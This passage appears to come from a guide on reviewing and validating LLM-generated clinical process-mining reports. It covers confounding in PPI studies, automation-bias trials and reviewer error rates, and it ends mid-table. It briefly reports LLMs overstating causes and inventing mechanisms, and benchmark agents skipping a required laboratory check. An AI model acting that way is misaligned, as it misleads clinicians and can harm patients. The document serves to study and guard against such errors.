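That warning deserves some weight because other results in the same model look implausible as drug effects. Users of anti-inflammatory painkillers or aspirin had a slightly lower rate of kidney decline (hazard ratio 0.91) and a much lower rate of death before any decline (0.71). But long-term use of these painkillers can damage the kidneys. Doctors generally avoid them in patients with weak kidneys, so a more likely explanation is that the people who took them were healthier. If the adjustment did not correct for that, it may not have fully corrected for differences between PPI and H2 blocker users either. The adjusted hazard ratio for death, 3.03, raises the same doubt, because a stomach-acid drug is very unlikely to triple the death rate within five years.

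More recent work by much of the same team suggests the effect is small. Chen, Abtahi and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal trajectories unravel the complex interplay of medication, cardiovascular events*, followed 294,734 new users who had normal or mildly reduced kidney function and no earlier hospital stay for a cardiovascular event. They adjusted for recorded differences between the groups and accounted for deaths before any kidney or cardiovascular event.

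| Outcome | Raw risk ratio, PPI against H2 blocker | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 1.28 | 1.10 (1.07–1.13) |
| Heart attack, heart failure or stroke | 1.35 | 0.97 (0.92–1.02) |

The raw figures suggested a higher cardiovascular risk with PPIs, but after adjustment there was no sign of one. A small difference in kidney risk remained. This figure, 1.10, is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.61, because the patients had healthier kidneys and the researchers defined kidney disease more broadly. Chen and colleagues also explain that doctors often prefer PPIs for more severe stomach disease, and prescribe them to prevent bleeding in patients who take anti-inflammatory painkillers or drugs against blood clots. Each of these reasons makes PPI users sicker than H2 blocker users before they start treatment.

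There is still reasonable evidence for a real effect. Both groups had a reason to take a stomach-acid drug, which makes this comparison fairer than one between PPI users and people who take nothing. Several other studies have linked PPIs to kidney disease, and there are plausible biological mechanisms. A reviewer who dismissed the finding as "just confounding" would overstate the evidence against a real effect.

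HealthProcessAI's merged reports left out most of this. The LLMs received maps and tables for each drug, but not the patients' ages or illnesses or the adjusted results, so they could not have worked out how much confounding mattered. Gemini's reports raised the problem in both kidney cases and DeepSeek's in one, but the merged report for the second case still suggested taking patients off the drug.

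Chen and colleagues also advise doctors to consider whether patients with weak kidneys need a PPI and for how long, so the LLMs' recommendation had some basis. But applying it to everyone would be dangerous. More than a quarter of the PPI users in the larger study took medicine against blood clots, and some of them may have been prescribed the PPI to prevent a serious bleed. A protocol based on the merged report alone could stop the PPI for these patients.

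In the other kidney case, Claude added a "hypomagnesemia pathway", the idea that PPIs harm the kidneys by lowering blood magnesium. Researchers consider this possible, but the process map contains no magnesium measurements, so the idea adds no evidence about these patients. A familiar mechanism can make a causal claim sound established without any new data to support it.

People make similar mistakes with hospital processes. Ardimento and colleagues attributed the higher mortality of the most closely monitored patients to those patients being sicker. They suggested that timely and consistent observation explained the lower mortality and shorter stays of patients checked four or five times a day, but differences in illness could explain that result too. If a report attributes a bad result to case mix and a good one to good care, the reviewer should test each explanation against both results.

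Reviewers of any treatment comparison should ask why patients got one treatment rather than another. If doctors had medical reasons for the choice, the raw difference between the groups is weak evidence about the treatment itself.

### What no log contains

Some explanations fail because the real cause was never in any table. The examples below add invented facts to the day in the sepsis department.

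| Finding from the log | Possible local explanation | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| A median of 125 minutes from antibiotic to ward | The ward had closed four beds after an outbreak | Bed-management records |
| D and F waited 100 and 110 minutes for an antibiotic | A nurse had left to accompany a patient to another hospital | Staff rota and shift notes |
| E had no recorded blood culture | The patient was receiving palliative care and declined blood tests | Patient's notes |

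The third explanation would also change the conformance figure. If E declined the test, staff respected the patient's wishes, and the missing culture should not count as a breach. The one-hour rule for antibiotics can also lead to a breach being counted wrongly. Suppose patient D came in with a broken wrist and developed a fever an hour after triage. The log would show 100 minutes from triage to antibiotic, but the guideline counts from the first sign of infection, and staff would have acted within 40 minutes of that.

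Local prescribing habits matter as well as events on the day. Chen and colleagues report that PPIs are generally the first choice for acid-related stomach conditions in Stockholm, and H2 blocker users made up fewer than 5% of the patients in their study. Those patients' doctors had departed from the usual choice, and the event log does not record why. In a region where doctors routinely prescribe both drugs, the same comparison would involve different kinds of patients.

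Context also limits which published figures a hospital can use. Ardimento and colleagues found a median emergency stay of 6.2 hours, but they studied only COVID-19 patients in one hospital group, during a period that included the peaks of the pandemic. They warn against generalising from the result. An LLM asked to compare a hospital's waits with published figures could quote the 6.2 hours correctly and still set a useless target.

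Adding local facts to the prompt can help if someone has checked them. But if the prompt mentions closed beds, an LLM may attribute every delay to them, even delays that occurred before the beds closed. The people who worked the shift can usually tell quickly whether the closure explains a delay, which is one reason to include them among the reviewers.

### Whether LLMs overstate causes

Recent tests suggest that LLMs infer causes too readily. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning* (2025) tested three models on healthcare scenarios that lacked the information needed to establish a cause. Psychologists use such scenarios to study the illusion of causality, such as the belief that a remedy works when patients recover just as often without it. All three models systematically inferred causes that the scenarios did not support.

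An LLM that receives a process map is in a similar position. The map shows that one event followed another, but gives little evidence of whether the first event made any difference. Bala and colleagues note that a transition between two milestones in their own logs shows order in time, not causation.

Access to medical literature may not solve the problem. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and Ansari (2026) asked eight models to assess 17 causal medical hypotheses and support their answers with published research. They concluded that the models cannot yet be fully trusted with this task. Seventeen hypotheses are too few to give a reliable error rate. Neither experiment used reports on process maps, and newer models may do better.

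HealthProcessAI's merged reports show what overstatement looks like in practice. The phrases on the left are from the team's summary of them.

| Phrase | What a reader may conclude | What the data could support |
|---|---|---|
| "Cardiac damage as gateway to sepsis" | Heart damage leads to sepsis | Some patients with all three blood tests had signs of heart damage before they met the definition of sepsis |
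| "57-93 h therapeutic window" | Treatment within this time prevents sepsis | A time between recorded states, with no data on whether treatment helped |
| "Enhanced GFR monitoring for PPI patients" | Everyone on a PPI needs more kidney tests | A question about older people in Stockholm whose kidney function was already reduced |

The phrase about monitoring is too general, but it doesn't invent a cause. The patients in that study had a median age of about 80, but "PPI patients" would also include a healthy 35-year-old with heartburn. This kind of change is easy to miss because it only leaves words out. A reviewer can catch it by writing down who was in the log, where and when, and checking whether the report's conclusion is still about those people.

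Human researchers also sometimes describe an association as a cause. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that PPI use "is associated with" a higher risk of progression, but in their conclusion that it "increases the risk". In the 2025 study, the researchers suggest that PPIs might raise cardiovascular risk indirectly, through kidney disease. They base this partly on the order of events and say it needs further validation. A hospital should hold its own analysts' reports to the same standard as an LLM's.

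### Rewriting a causal sentence

When a sentence claims more than the data support, reviewers can often cut it down to the supported part instead of deleting it. For example, an LLM might write from the larger kidney study, "PPIs speed up kidney decline, so doctors should take patients off them."

"PPIs speed up" has to go, because the study compared people who took different drugs for reasons that the researchers could only partly measure. The patients, place and period need to go in, along with the result for H2 blocker users, since 9.0% means little alone. The raw shares also need the adjusted result beside them. The recommendation should become a separate question for clinicians, who can weigh the kidney risk against the risk of bleeding. That leaves a longer and less exciting claim:

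A study followed adults in Stockholm who had a recent kidney test and first collected a PPI or an H2 blocker between 2007 and 2010. By the end of 2011, 9.0% of PPI users and 3.4% of H2 blocker users had a recorded loss of at least 30% of their kidney function. The PPI users were older and had more illnesses at the start. After adjustment for the recorded differences, their rate of kidney decline, dialysis or transplant was still higher (hazard ratio 1.61), but the study cannot show how much of this, if any, the drug caused.

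## Choosing reviewers and testing whether they catch errors

Correcting the sentence about stomach-acid drugs (PPIs) required knowledge of the Stockholm database, statistics and why doctors prescribe these drugs. Few people in a hospital know all three, and checking a generated report on an emergency department can require just as wide a range of knowledge. A hospital therefore needs several reviewers, each checking the claims they can judge. It also needs to estimate how many errors they miss, because in one experiment doctors who edited AI-written drafts missed two-thirds of the errors.

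### Who can judge which claim

There seems to be no published standard for who should review a process-mining report, so the division of work below is based on what each person can find out.

| Kind of claim | Example | Reviewer | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | "The median wait from triage to antibiotic was 65 minutes." | Process analyst | The query and its result |
| Recording practice | "One patient had no blood culture." | Data owner (whoever is responsible for the system that supplied the events) | Who enters the event, when, and what a gap means |
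| Local explanation | "Slow handovers delayed the move to the ward." | Nurses, doctors and bed managers who work in the pathway | What happened on that shift |
| Cause and effect | "Taking the culture first delays the antibiotic." | Epidemiologist or statistician | Whether the two groups of patients were alike |
| Recommendation | "Give the antibiotic at triage." | Clinical safety officer | What could harm patients if staff followed the advice |
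| Experience | "Patients found the wait acceptable." | Patients or their families | What the wait was like, and what staff told them |

In the English NHS, a clinical safety officer is the registered clinician responsible for assessing the safety of a health IT system. Elsewhere, a patient-safety lead could do this part of the review. For the advice on antibiotics, the officer or lead should also consult emergency doctors and, because of the effect on blood cultures, a microbiologist.

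Some sentences need several reviewers. One example is the claim that low nurse staffing added to the delays for patients D and F. The analyst can establish that the log has no staffing data, and the nurse in charge can check the rota. If the department was short of nurses, a statistician still has to test whether waits are longer on other short-staffed afternoons, because two late patients on one day are very weak evidence that staffing contributed.

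Agreement from ward staff doesn't settle a causal claim either, because they may believe the same familiar explanation that the LLM learned from its training texts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that fluent explanations make LLM advice seem more credible, and that over-reliance on this advice may then amplify a model's lack of caution about causes.

Patient E could say whether staff offered a blood test, and any of the six patients could say how long they had felt ill before arriving, which the log does not record. Patients are easy to forget because they appear in the log only as case numbers.

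A small hospital may not have six people to spare, but one person can take on more than one role. An analyst and somebody who works in the pathway are probably enough for exploring data. A group that wants to change how staff treat sepsis should cover every role in the table.

### Why one signature is not enough

A senior emergency doctor may be the best single judge of whether the advice on antibiotics is safe, but cannot tell from the text that a 35-minute wait is based on only two patients. The doctor also may not know that a ward clerk enters all transfers at the end of the shift. A signature does not show which sentences the doctor checked.

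Suppliers of AI scribes often point out that a clinician signs every note, and Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested how much that clinician has to catch. They ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. AI models confirmed the errors, but two clinicians who rechecked samples upheld 32 of 33. Two of the products described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. A doctor who took the call would know that there had been no examination, but the person who signs a process-mining report was absent from nearly all the care it describes and cannot check it against memory in the same way.

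A doctor's satisfaction with a text is also weak evidence of its quality. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated answers to complex medical questions, and their satisfaction did not correlate with the quality of the citations. The study concludes that nobody should rely on physicians as gatekeepers for such tools. That conclusion is rather strong, since citations are only one part of an answer, but the finding is a good reason to ask reviewers what they checked as well as whether they approve.

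The tool's developer should take part in the review, because the developer knows best which traces the software drops and what the prompt contains. But a developer who is the only reviewer also decides how strict the review is, which can change the result enormously. In *One note in three*, an AI reviewer assessed the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject every suspected error it reasonably could, and 79.0% under a more lenient instruction. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), cites a supplier's study in which changing the criterion lowered the hallucination rate on the same 100 notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. A developer could publish the lower figure in good faith. Fox's company, Composo, evaluates AI output, so it benefits when buyers distrust suppliers' tests, but the team has released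 its prompts and findings for others to check.

Reviewers who know the data well can also miss errors, as HealthProcessAI's kidney cases show. If a hospital builds its own tool, the analyst who wrote the prompt counts as the developer, so a colleague should check the figures.

### How many errors doctors catch

The experiment closest to this kind of review is by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. In a survey, 90% of the doctors called the drafts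 trustworthy.

The researchers checked whether the error remained in the doctor's final version, so a doctor who noticed an error but left it in as harmless also counted as having missed it. The sample is small, and four errors cannot represent every kind. Still, a hospital would want to know about an error that two-thirds of its doctors would pass on to a patient, whatever their reason.

These doctors apparently found omissions no harder to catch than false statements. Fox and colleagues report that, in what seems to be the same experiment, the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of each. In Fox's own tests, LLM judges did little better than chance on omissions, so people are particularly useful for noticing what a report leaves out.

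Reviewers do better on some other tasks. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which radiologists looked for planted errors, including spelling mistakes and left-right confusions, in 200 radiology reports. Fox and colleagues also collected two results on omissions, one from clinicians who had the source document beside them and one from radiologists who looked for missing words. The table gives all of these results as miss rates.

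| Reviewers | Task | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors | Edit AI-drafted replies to patients | 67% |
| Clinicians with the source document | Find omissions in medical summaries | 50% |
| 12 radiologists | Find missing words that the rest of the text gives away | 38% on average, from 8% to 58% |
| Attending and resident radiologists | Find planted errors in radiology reports | 20% |
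| Senior radiologists | Same | 11% |

The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but reviewers seem to miss fewer errors when the text itself contains the clue. A careful reader will notice if one line of a report mentions the left kidney and the next mentions the right, but can't tell from the sentence "the median wait was 35 minutes" alone whether the number is wrong. A doctor who reads a process-mining report without the log is therefore probably closer to the top of the table than to the bottom.

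Some studies are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 LLM drafts found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, but the least experienced left it in. These doctors were checking notes about individual patients, where it is fairly easy to recognise a procedure that wasn't performed.

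Correcting details may not improve the judgements in a text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors oversaw consultations that an AI system held with patient actors. They consistently corrected invented details, and many of their edits shortened wordy notes. But independent evaluators who compared the edited and unedited notes found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. A reviewer of a process-mining report could similarly correct its details and shorten its sentences but leave a bad recommendation in place.

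Software that highlights suspect sentences helps only partly. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed LLM-written summaries with and without such flags. With the flags, they removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences. The flags pointed to 56.7% of the true omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% in parts of the source that the software had not marked, so reviewers have to read those parts too. The percentages are rough because only three clinicians took part.

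### The dispute over automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The FDA gives automation bias as one reason for its criterion on independent review.

The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls the FDA's position on automation bias controversial. It objects that the agency supports its concern with a single article, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 2004, before smartphones were widespread. It adds that doctors make critical, urgent decisions throughout their work. Cooley advises life sciences companies, many of which would prefer lighter rules, but its complaint about the citation is fair, because a 2004 aeronautics article is weak support for a rule about medical software in 2026.

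The FDA could have cited much better evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* mentions a 2010 review covering aviation, medicine and the military, and a 2012 systematic review centred on clinical decision support. Recent experiments have also tested doctors by giving them faulty AI advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the patients. Three assessors then scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

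| | Error-free advice | Advice with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Even in the second group, three of the six pieces of advice were sound, so the effect on the other three was probably larger than these averages. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The course was clearly not enough to prevent the effect, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

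The form of an LLM's advice also affects how often reviewers repeat its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists had no LLM support, and the others received a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the LLM was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases with the single diagnosis, about 30% with the reasoning, and 63% to 80% with the ranked list. A few may have made the same mistake independently, so these figures may somewhat overstate how often radiologists followed the advice.

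Radiologists who saw the LLM's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM. But the LLM was also right more often in that format, which may explain the gain. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison left out many of the cases where LLM support mattered most, so it is still unclear whether generated reports should explain their reasoning at length.

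Experience seems to protect doctors more in some tasks than in others. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers, false AI findings strongly influenced the inexperienced readers but not the very experienced ones, who rated 19 of 30 unremarkable cases correctly with or without the false findings. A senior reviewer is a sensible choice, but given the mammography result, the hospital should not assume that seniority is enough.

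Choosing reviewers who are sceptical of AI may not help either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which a wrong AI classification influenced most physicians, whatever they thought of AI. Warning labels also offer little protection. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

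Automation bias therefore seems real, but AI advice can still do more good than harm overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved alone. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the fluent prose of LLMs could plausibly make the bias worse, but this has not been tested. The bias is also hard to separate from ordinary inattention. All of Biro's doctors worked with AI drafts, so nobody knows how many of the same errors they would have missed in a colleague's draft.

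None of these experiments used process-mining reports. Most concerned one patient at a time, sometimes under time pressure, while a committee can take a week over a report on last year's waiting times. That should reduce the bias. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to check, and it is especially hard to check an explanation of why a whole department is slow.

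### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a report contains five serious errors and a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each one. This is close to the average for the 12 radiologists who looked for missing words. On average, the reviewer catches three errors and leaves two. If a second reviewer also has a 60% chance of catching each error, and the two don't tend to miss the same ones, the average number left is

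5 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

Even after two reviewers, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five errors remains, compared with 92% after one reviewer. At the miss rate in Biro's experiment, one reviewer would leave 3.3 of the five errors on average, and two would leave 2.2.

Reviewers often miss the same errors. Suppose three of a report's five errors are wrong figures and two are wrong explanations. An analyst who catches 90% of the wrong figures but only 15% of the wrong explanations catches 60% of the errors overall. How many errors remain after the next review depends heavily on who does it.

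| Second reviewer | Share of the five errors this person catches alone | Errors left after both |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 |
| Another analyst with the same strengths | 60% | 1.5 |
| Somebody equally good at both kinds | 60% | 0.8 |
| A nurse who catches 15% of the figures and 90% of the explanations | 45% | 0.4 |

The nurse catches the fewest errors alone but is the most useful partner for the analyst. If the second reviewer missed the same two errors as the first, the extra review would not help.

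Different kinds of checker can complement each other. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested software checkers on faults planted in the work of AI agents that carried out clinical tasks. A set of fixed rules caught 71% of the faults, and a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, close to the roughly 96% expected if their misses were independent. A third checker, the benchmark's own grading program, caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 cases in which an agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A checker, whether a person or a program, can have a high overall catch rate and still miss every error of one type.

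*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* calls double reading resource-intensive and imperfect, and notes that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors. It makes sense to focus double reading on reports that could change a care pathway.

### A review routine

Reviewers should form their own view before they read the report. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people who had to decide before seeing an AI recommendation relied on it less. For the invented sepsis department, the analyst would give each reviewer the process map and the true waits from the log, and ask them to write down the longest delays and the likely reasons. A nurse might write "no beds after lunch" and would then notice if the report didn't mention beds. Someone who read the report first would have nothing to remind them of what was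 missing.

Reviewers should first read the report separately, without discussing it. Otherwise a confident consultant can persuade the others before they have looked. Each reviewer marks the claims they can judge and leaves the rest blank, so that a blank isn't mistaken for approval. Links from figures to their queries are useful at this stage. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it in other situations.

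Reviewers also need enough time. If a report contains 30 claims and each takes two minutes to check, one reading takes an hour, not counting calls to the laboratory. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing AI drafts may take physicians longer than writing the replies themselves, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. A hospital should record how long reviews take. If a careful review regularly takes longer than an analyst would need to write the report, the tool isn't worth using for that purpose.

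To learn how much their reviewers miss, hospitals can plant known errors in copies of old reports. Each kind of reviewer should have something to find. In a copy of the sepsis report, the planted errors might include these:

- "Every patient reached the ward within four hours of arrival." Patient D took four and a half.
- "Taking a blood culture first adds nearly an hour to the wait." The difference between the groups is 57.5 minutes, but patients C and E may have looked sicker.
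- "Staff can leave out the blood culture at busy times." Doctors need the result to choose the right drug.
- No mention of the three patients who waited more than an hour. This tests whether reviewers notice an omission.

Some copies should contain no planted errors, to show how often reviewers raise false alarms. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read altered radiology reports without knowing how many errors each contained. They logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, and an average of 4.2 per reading of reports with five to seven. But they judged 71% of the hallucinations clinically insignificant, though the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant. A clinician who isn't taking part in the test should confirm beforehand that the planted errors would matter.

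A reviewer who finds three out of five planted errors has scored 60%, but the true detection rate could plausibly be between 23% and 88%. With 30 out of 50, the range narrows to between 46% and 72%, so it is better to use more errors, spread over several reports and months. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual. The altered copies must carry a clear label after the test, and nobody should file them with the real reports.

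Reviewers will disagree, and their disagreements are worth keeping. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians agreed only weakly on whether an automated judge's flags were genuine (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A written severity scale can help. In Fox and colleagues' own research, two clinicians using such a scale gave the same grade as AI graders that had used it earlier on 25 of 32 items, and differed by at most one grade on the rest.

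For each disputed claim, the record should include every reviewer's first verdict, the evidence and the final wording. A vote is a poor way to settle a dispute, because a bed manager who knows that the ward had closed four beds is right even if four other reviewers find slow handovers a plausible explanation.

The separate lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds six errors and another finds five, with three on both lists. The second reviewer found three of the first one's six, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the total is ten. Together the two found eight, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same kind of error, and with numbers this small it could easily be wrong by several errors. But if the two lists hardly overlap, the report probably contains many more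 errors and should go back to the analyst before anyone uses it.

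## Designing a clinical validation study

Reviewers who check one generated report learn little about the next one. A clinical validation study estimates how often a tool's reports are wrong, how much the errors matter and what happens when staff act on them. There seems to be no published study of this kind on LLM-written process-mining reports, so a hospital must run its own or ask the supplier for one. Several teams have tested LLMs on a related task, turning clinical text into event logs, and their methods include both examples to follow and mistakes to avoid.

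### The order of evidence

The cheapest evidence should come first, because a tool that gets waiting times wrong doesn't need an expensive trial.

| Stage of evidence | What the study measures | For the sepsis report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of claims that are wrong, compared with an independently made reference | Compare the report with the full log, the staff rota and patients' notes |
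| Stability | How much the claims change over repeated runs and after model updates | Generate the report five times from the same log |
| Another site | Whether accuracy holds where staff record events differently | Repeat the comparison in a second emergency department |
| Staff decisions | Whether readers choose better or worse with the report | Ask staff which delay to tackle, with and without the report |
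| Care | Whether patients benefit or come to harm | Measure waits, useful blood culture results and deaths |

*A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (2026) follows much of this order for a different task, judging the reliability of medical trials. The researchers built a reference, tested their model on outside data, and then had reviewers verify its judgements.

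A good result at one stage doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. A report with no false claims may still lead managers to spend their budget on a minor delay. A late stage also can't replace an early one. Waits might fall after a badly wrong report simply because it drew managers' attention to the department.

How much validation a hospital needs depends on which of the four steps of use it is planning. The requirements below are a judgement based on the consequences of an error, not a regulator's rule.

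| Use | Evidence needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| 1. Exploring data | None, if an analyst checks every report against the log; these checks supply the first accuracy figures |
| 2. Choosing service improvements | Accuracy and stability on the hospital's own logs |
| 3. Changing a care pathway | Accuracy, stability and the effect on staff decisions; the hospital then measures the effect on care from the day of the change |
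| 4. Advising on an individual patient | All five stages, plus whatever device law requires |

A hospital that buys a tool tested elsewhere should repeat the accuracy test on its own logs. A hospital that built its own tool and uses it only in the emergency department doesn't need to test it at a second hospital. But it should test the tool again before using it on surgical wards, where staff may record events in a different system.

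To change a pathway, the hospital also needs evidence about the treatment. Even an error-free report on the sepsis log would not show that giving the antibiotic at triage is safe. That evidence has to come from clinical trials and guidelines, whoever suggested the change.

### An independent reference

To count errors, a study needs a reference record of what a correct report would contain. The people who make this record should not have seen the generated report and should use sources the LLM did not have.

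The sources available to raters affect which omissions they can find. In *Turning dialogues into event data* (2025), researchers transcribed 27 recorded home visits by district nurses and had a GPT model list the nursing interventions, using a standard classification. The model showed "reasonable ability" when nurse and patient talked about an activity explicitly and as it happened, but had difficulty when the information was implicit, ambiguous or missing from the conversation. If a nurse checked a wound without mentioning it, a rater with only the transcript would miss the check and score the model's list as complete, but an observer in the room would notice the omission.

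For a process-mining report, the reference should draw on the staff rota, patients' notes and accounts from people who worked the shifts, as well as the full log.

The nursing team revised its prompts over several rounds, with computer scientists and nurse researchers working together. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but if a team tests the final prompt on the material used to improve it, the result will look better than it should. A hospital should therefore set some logs aside for the final test. Its own unpublished logs are best, because an LLM may have seen public datasets during training.

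The team must also set its definitions before the test. In *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2025) used LLMs to turn 2,139 published case reports into timelines. In a small test, they also asked an LLM when sepsis began. When it used a full organ-function score, its answer matched the clinician's exactly in six of nine cases, with an average error of 3.4 hours. With a quicker bedside score, the average error was about 126 hours. The model had the same reports both times, so most of the difference came from the definition. In the invented department, the team would have to decide whether the wait for an antibiotic starts at arrival, triage or the first sign of infection.

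The finished reference should list the correct figures with their queries, the explanations the evidence supports, and the findings a good report should mention. Reviewers need the list of expected findings to count a report's omissions.

### What the clinicians score

The team should draw the test reports at random from those the tool would produce in normal use, including reports on small or messy logs. If the developer picks the reports, the error rate applies only to those reports. The team must keep the model version, prompt and settings the same throughout the study.

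For each sampled log, an analyst who hasn't seen the LLM's report also writes one, using the same template and a realistic time limit. These reports provide a baseline for judging the LLM's error rate. If the LLM makes errors in 3% of its claims, it may be an improvement over analysts who make errors in 6% of theirs, but it may not be worth using if analysts make almost none.

Two clinicians then score each report separately, without knowing whether an LLM or a person wrote it. Removing obvious differences in layout helps, but style may still reveal the author. After all the scoring is done, the team can ask the clinicians to guess who wrote each report. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and their opinions of AI may have affected the scores.

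The clinicians should record hallucinations and omissions separately and grade the severity of each. For the sepsis report, their score sheet might look like this:

| Finding | Type | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| "Low nurse staffing added to the delays." | Hallucination: the log has no staffing data | Moderate, because money could go to the wrong problem |
| "The median wait for an antibiotic was 35 minutes." | Hallucination: the log gives 65 | Serious, because the delay looks acceptable |
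| "Patient B arrived at 09:16." | Hallucination: the log gives 09:15 | Minor |
| No mention of the three patients who waited more than an hour | Omission | Serious |

A combined score could hide a bad trade-off, because a tool can avoid false statements by writing less. Noroozizadeh and Weiss found a similar effect when they removed the worked examples from the prompt for one model, Llama 3.3. The share of event pairs it put in the right order rose from 91% to 94%, but the share of the clinicians' events it found fell from 76% to 64%.

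The study should report how well the two clinicians agreed before they discussed their scores, with a separate kappa for each type of error. A third person can then settle the differences. Some disagreement between experts is normal. When two clinicians in the sepsis project built timelines from the same five case reports, only 68% of their events matched. One LLM, DeepSeek-R1, matched 66% of the first clinician's events and 77% of the second's. The 66% is close to the clinicians' agreement with each other, but readers could mistake it for a clear failure if the study didn't report that agreement.

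### Repeated runs and model updates

An LLM picks each piece of text at random from a set of likely options, so it can produce different output from the same input, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains. The study should therefore run each test log through the tool several times. Noroozizadeh and Weiss ran four models five times each on ten case reports. Between 82% and 95% of the events in the first run reappeared in later runs.

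A change of model can matter far more. In their stroke study, Leonardi and colleagues used LLMs to extract rules from the Italian guideline. Gemini found 16 rules, while Google's NotebookLM found 161. If a hospital validated a conformance report based on one set, the result would provide little evidence about a report based on the other.

HealthProcessAI gets its models through OpenRouter, a service that offers automated updates. The updates are convenient for research, but a hospital could end up using a model it had never tested. The contract should let the hospital keep a fixed version, and the team should keep the test logs and references so that it can repeat the accuracy test before switching to a new version.

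### How many claims to check

Suppose a tool gets a share *p* of its claims wrong. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding none in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the clinicians find no errors in 60 claims, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%, compared with about 1% if they find none in 300. One error in 300 would raise this upper limit to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%.

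Claims in the same report are rarely independent. In HealthProcessAI's kidney case, the wrong death rate for users of one drug also produced a wrong ratio between the two drugs. Statisticians describe this clustering with a correlation, which is 0 if an error in one claim has no bearing on the others and 1 if all the claims in a report are right or wrong together. For reports with *m* claims each and a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of claims is

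*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Twenty reports of 15 claims each contain 300 claims. If the correlation between claims in the same report is 0.1, these count as 300 / (1 + 14 × 0.1) = 125 independent claims. Finding no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 3/125, or 2.4%. Checking more reports lowers this limit faster than checking more claims in each report.

| Sample | Claims checked | Effective number | Upper limit if no errors |
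|---|---|---|---|
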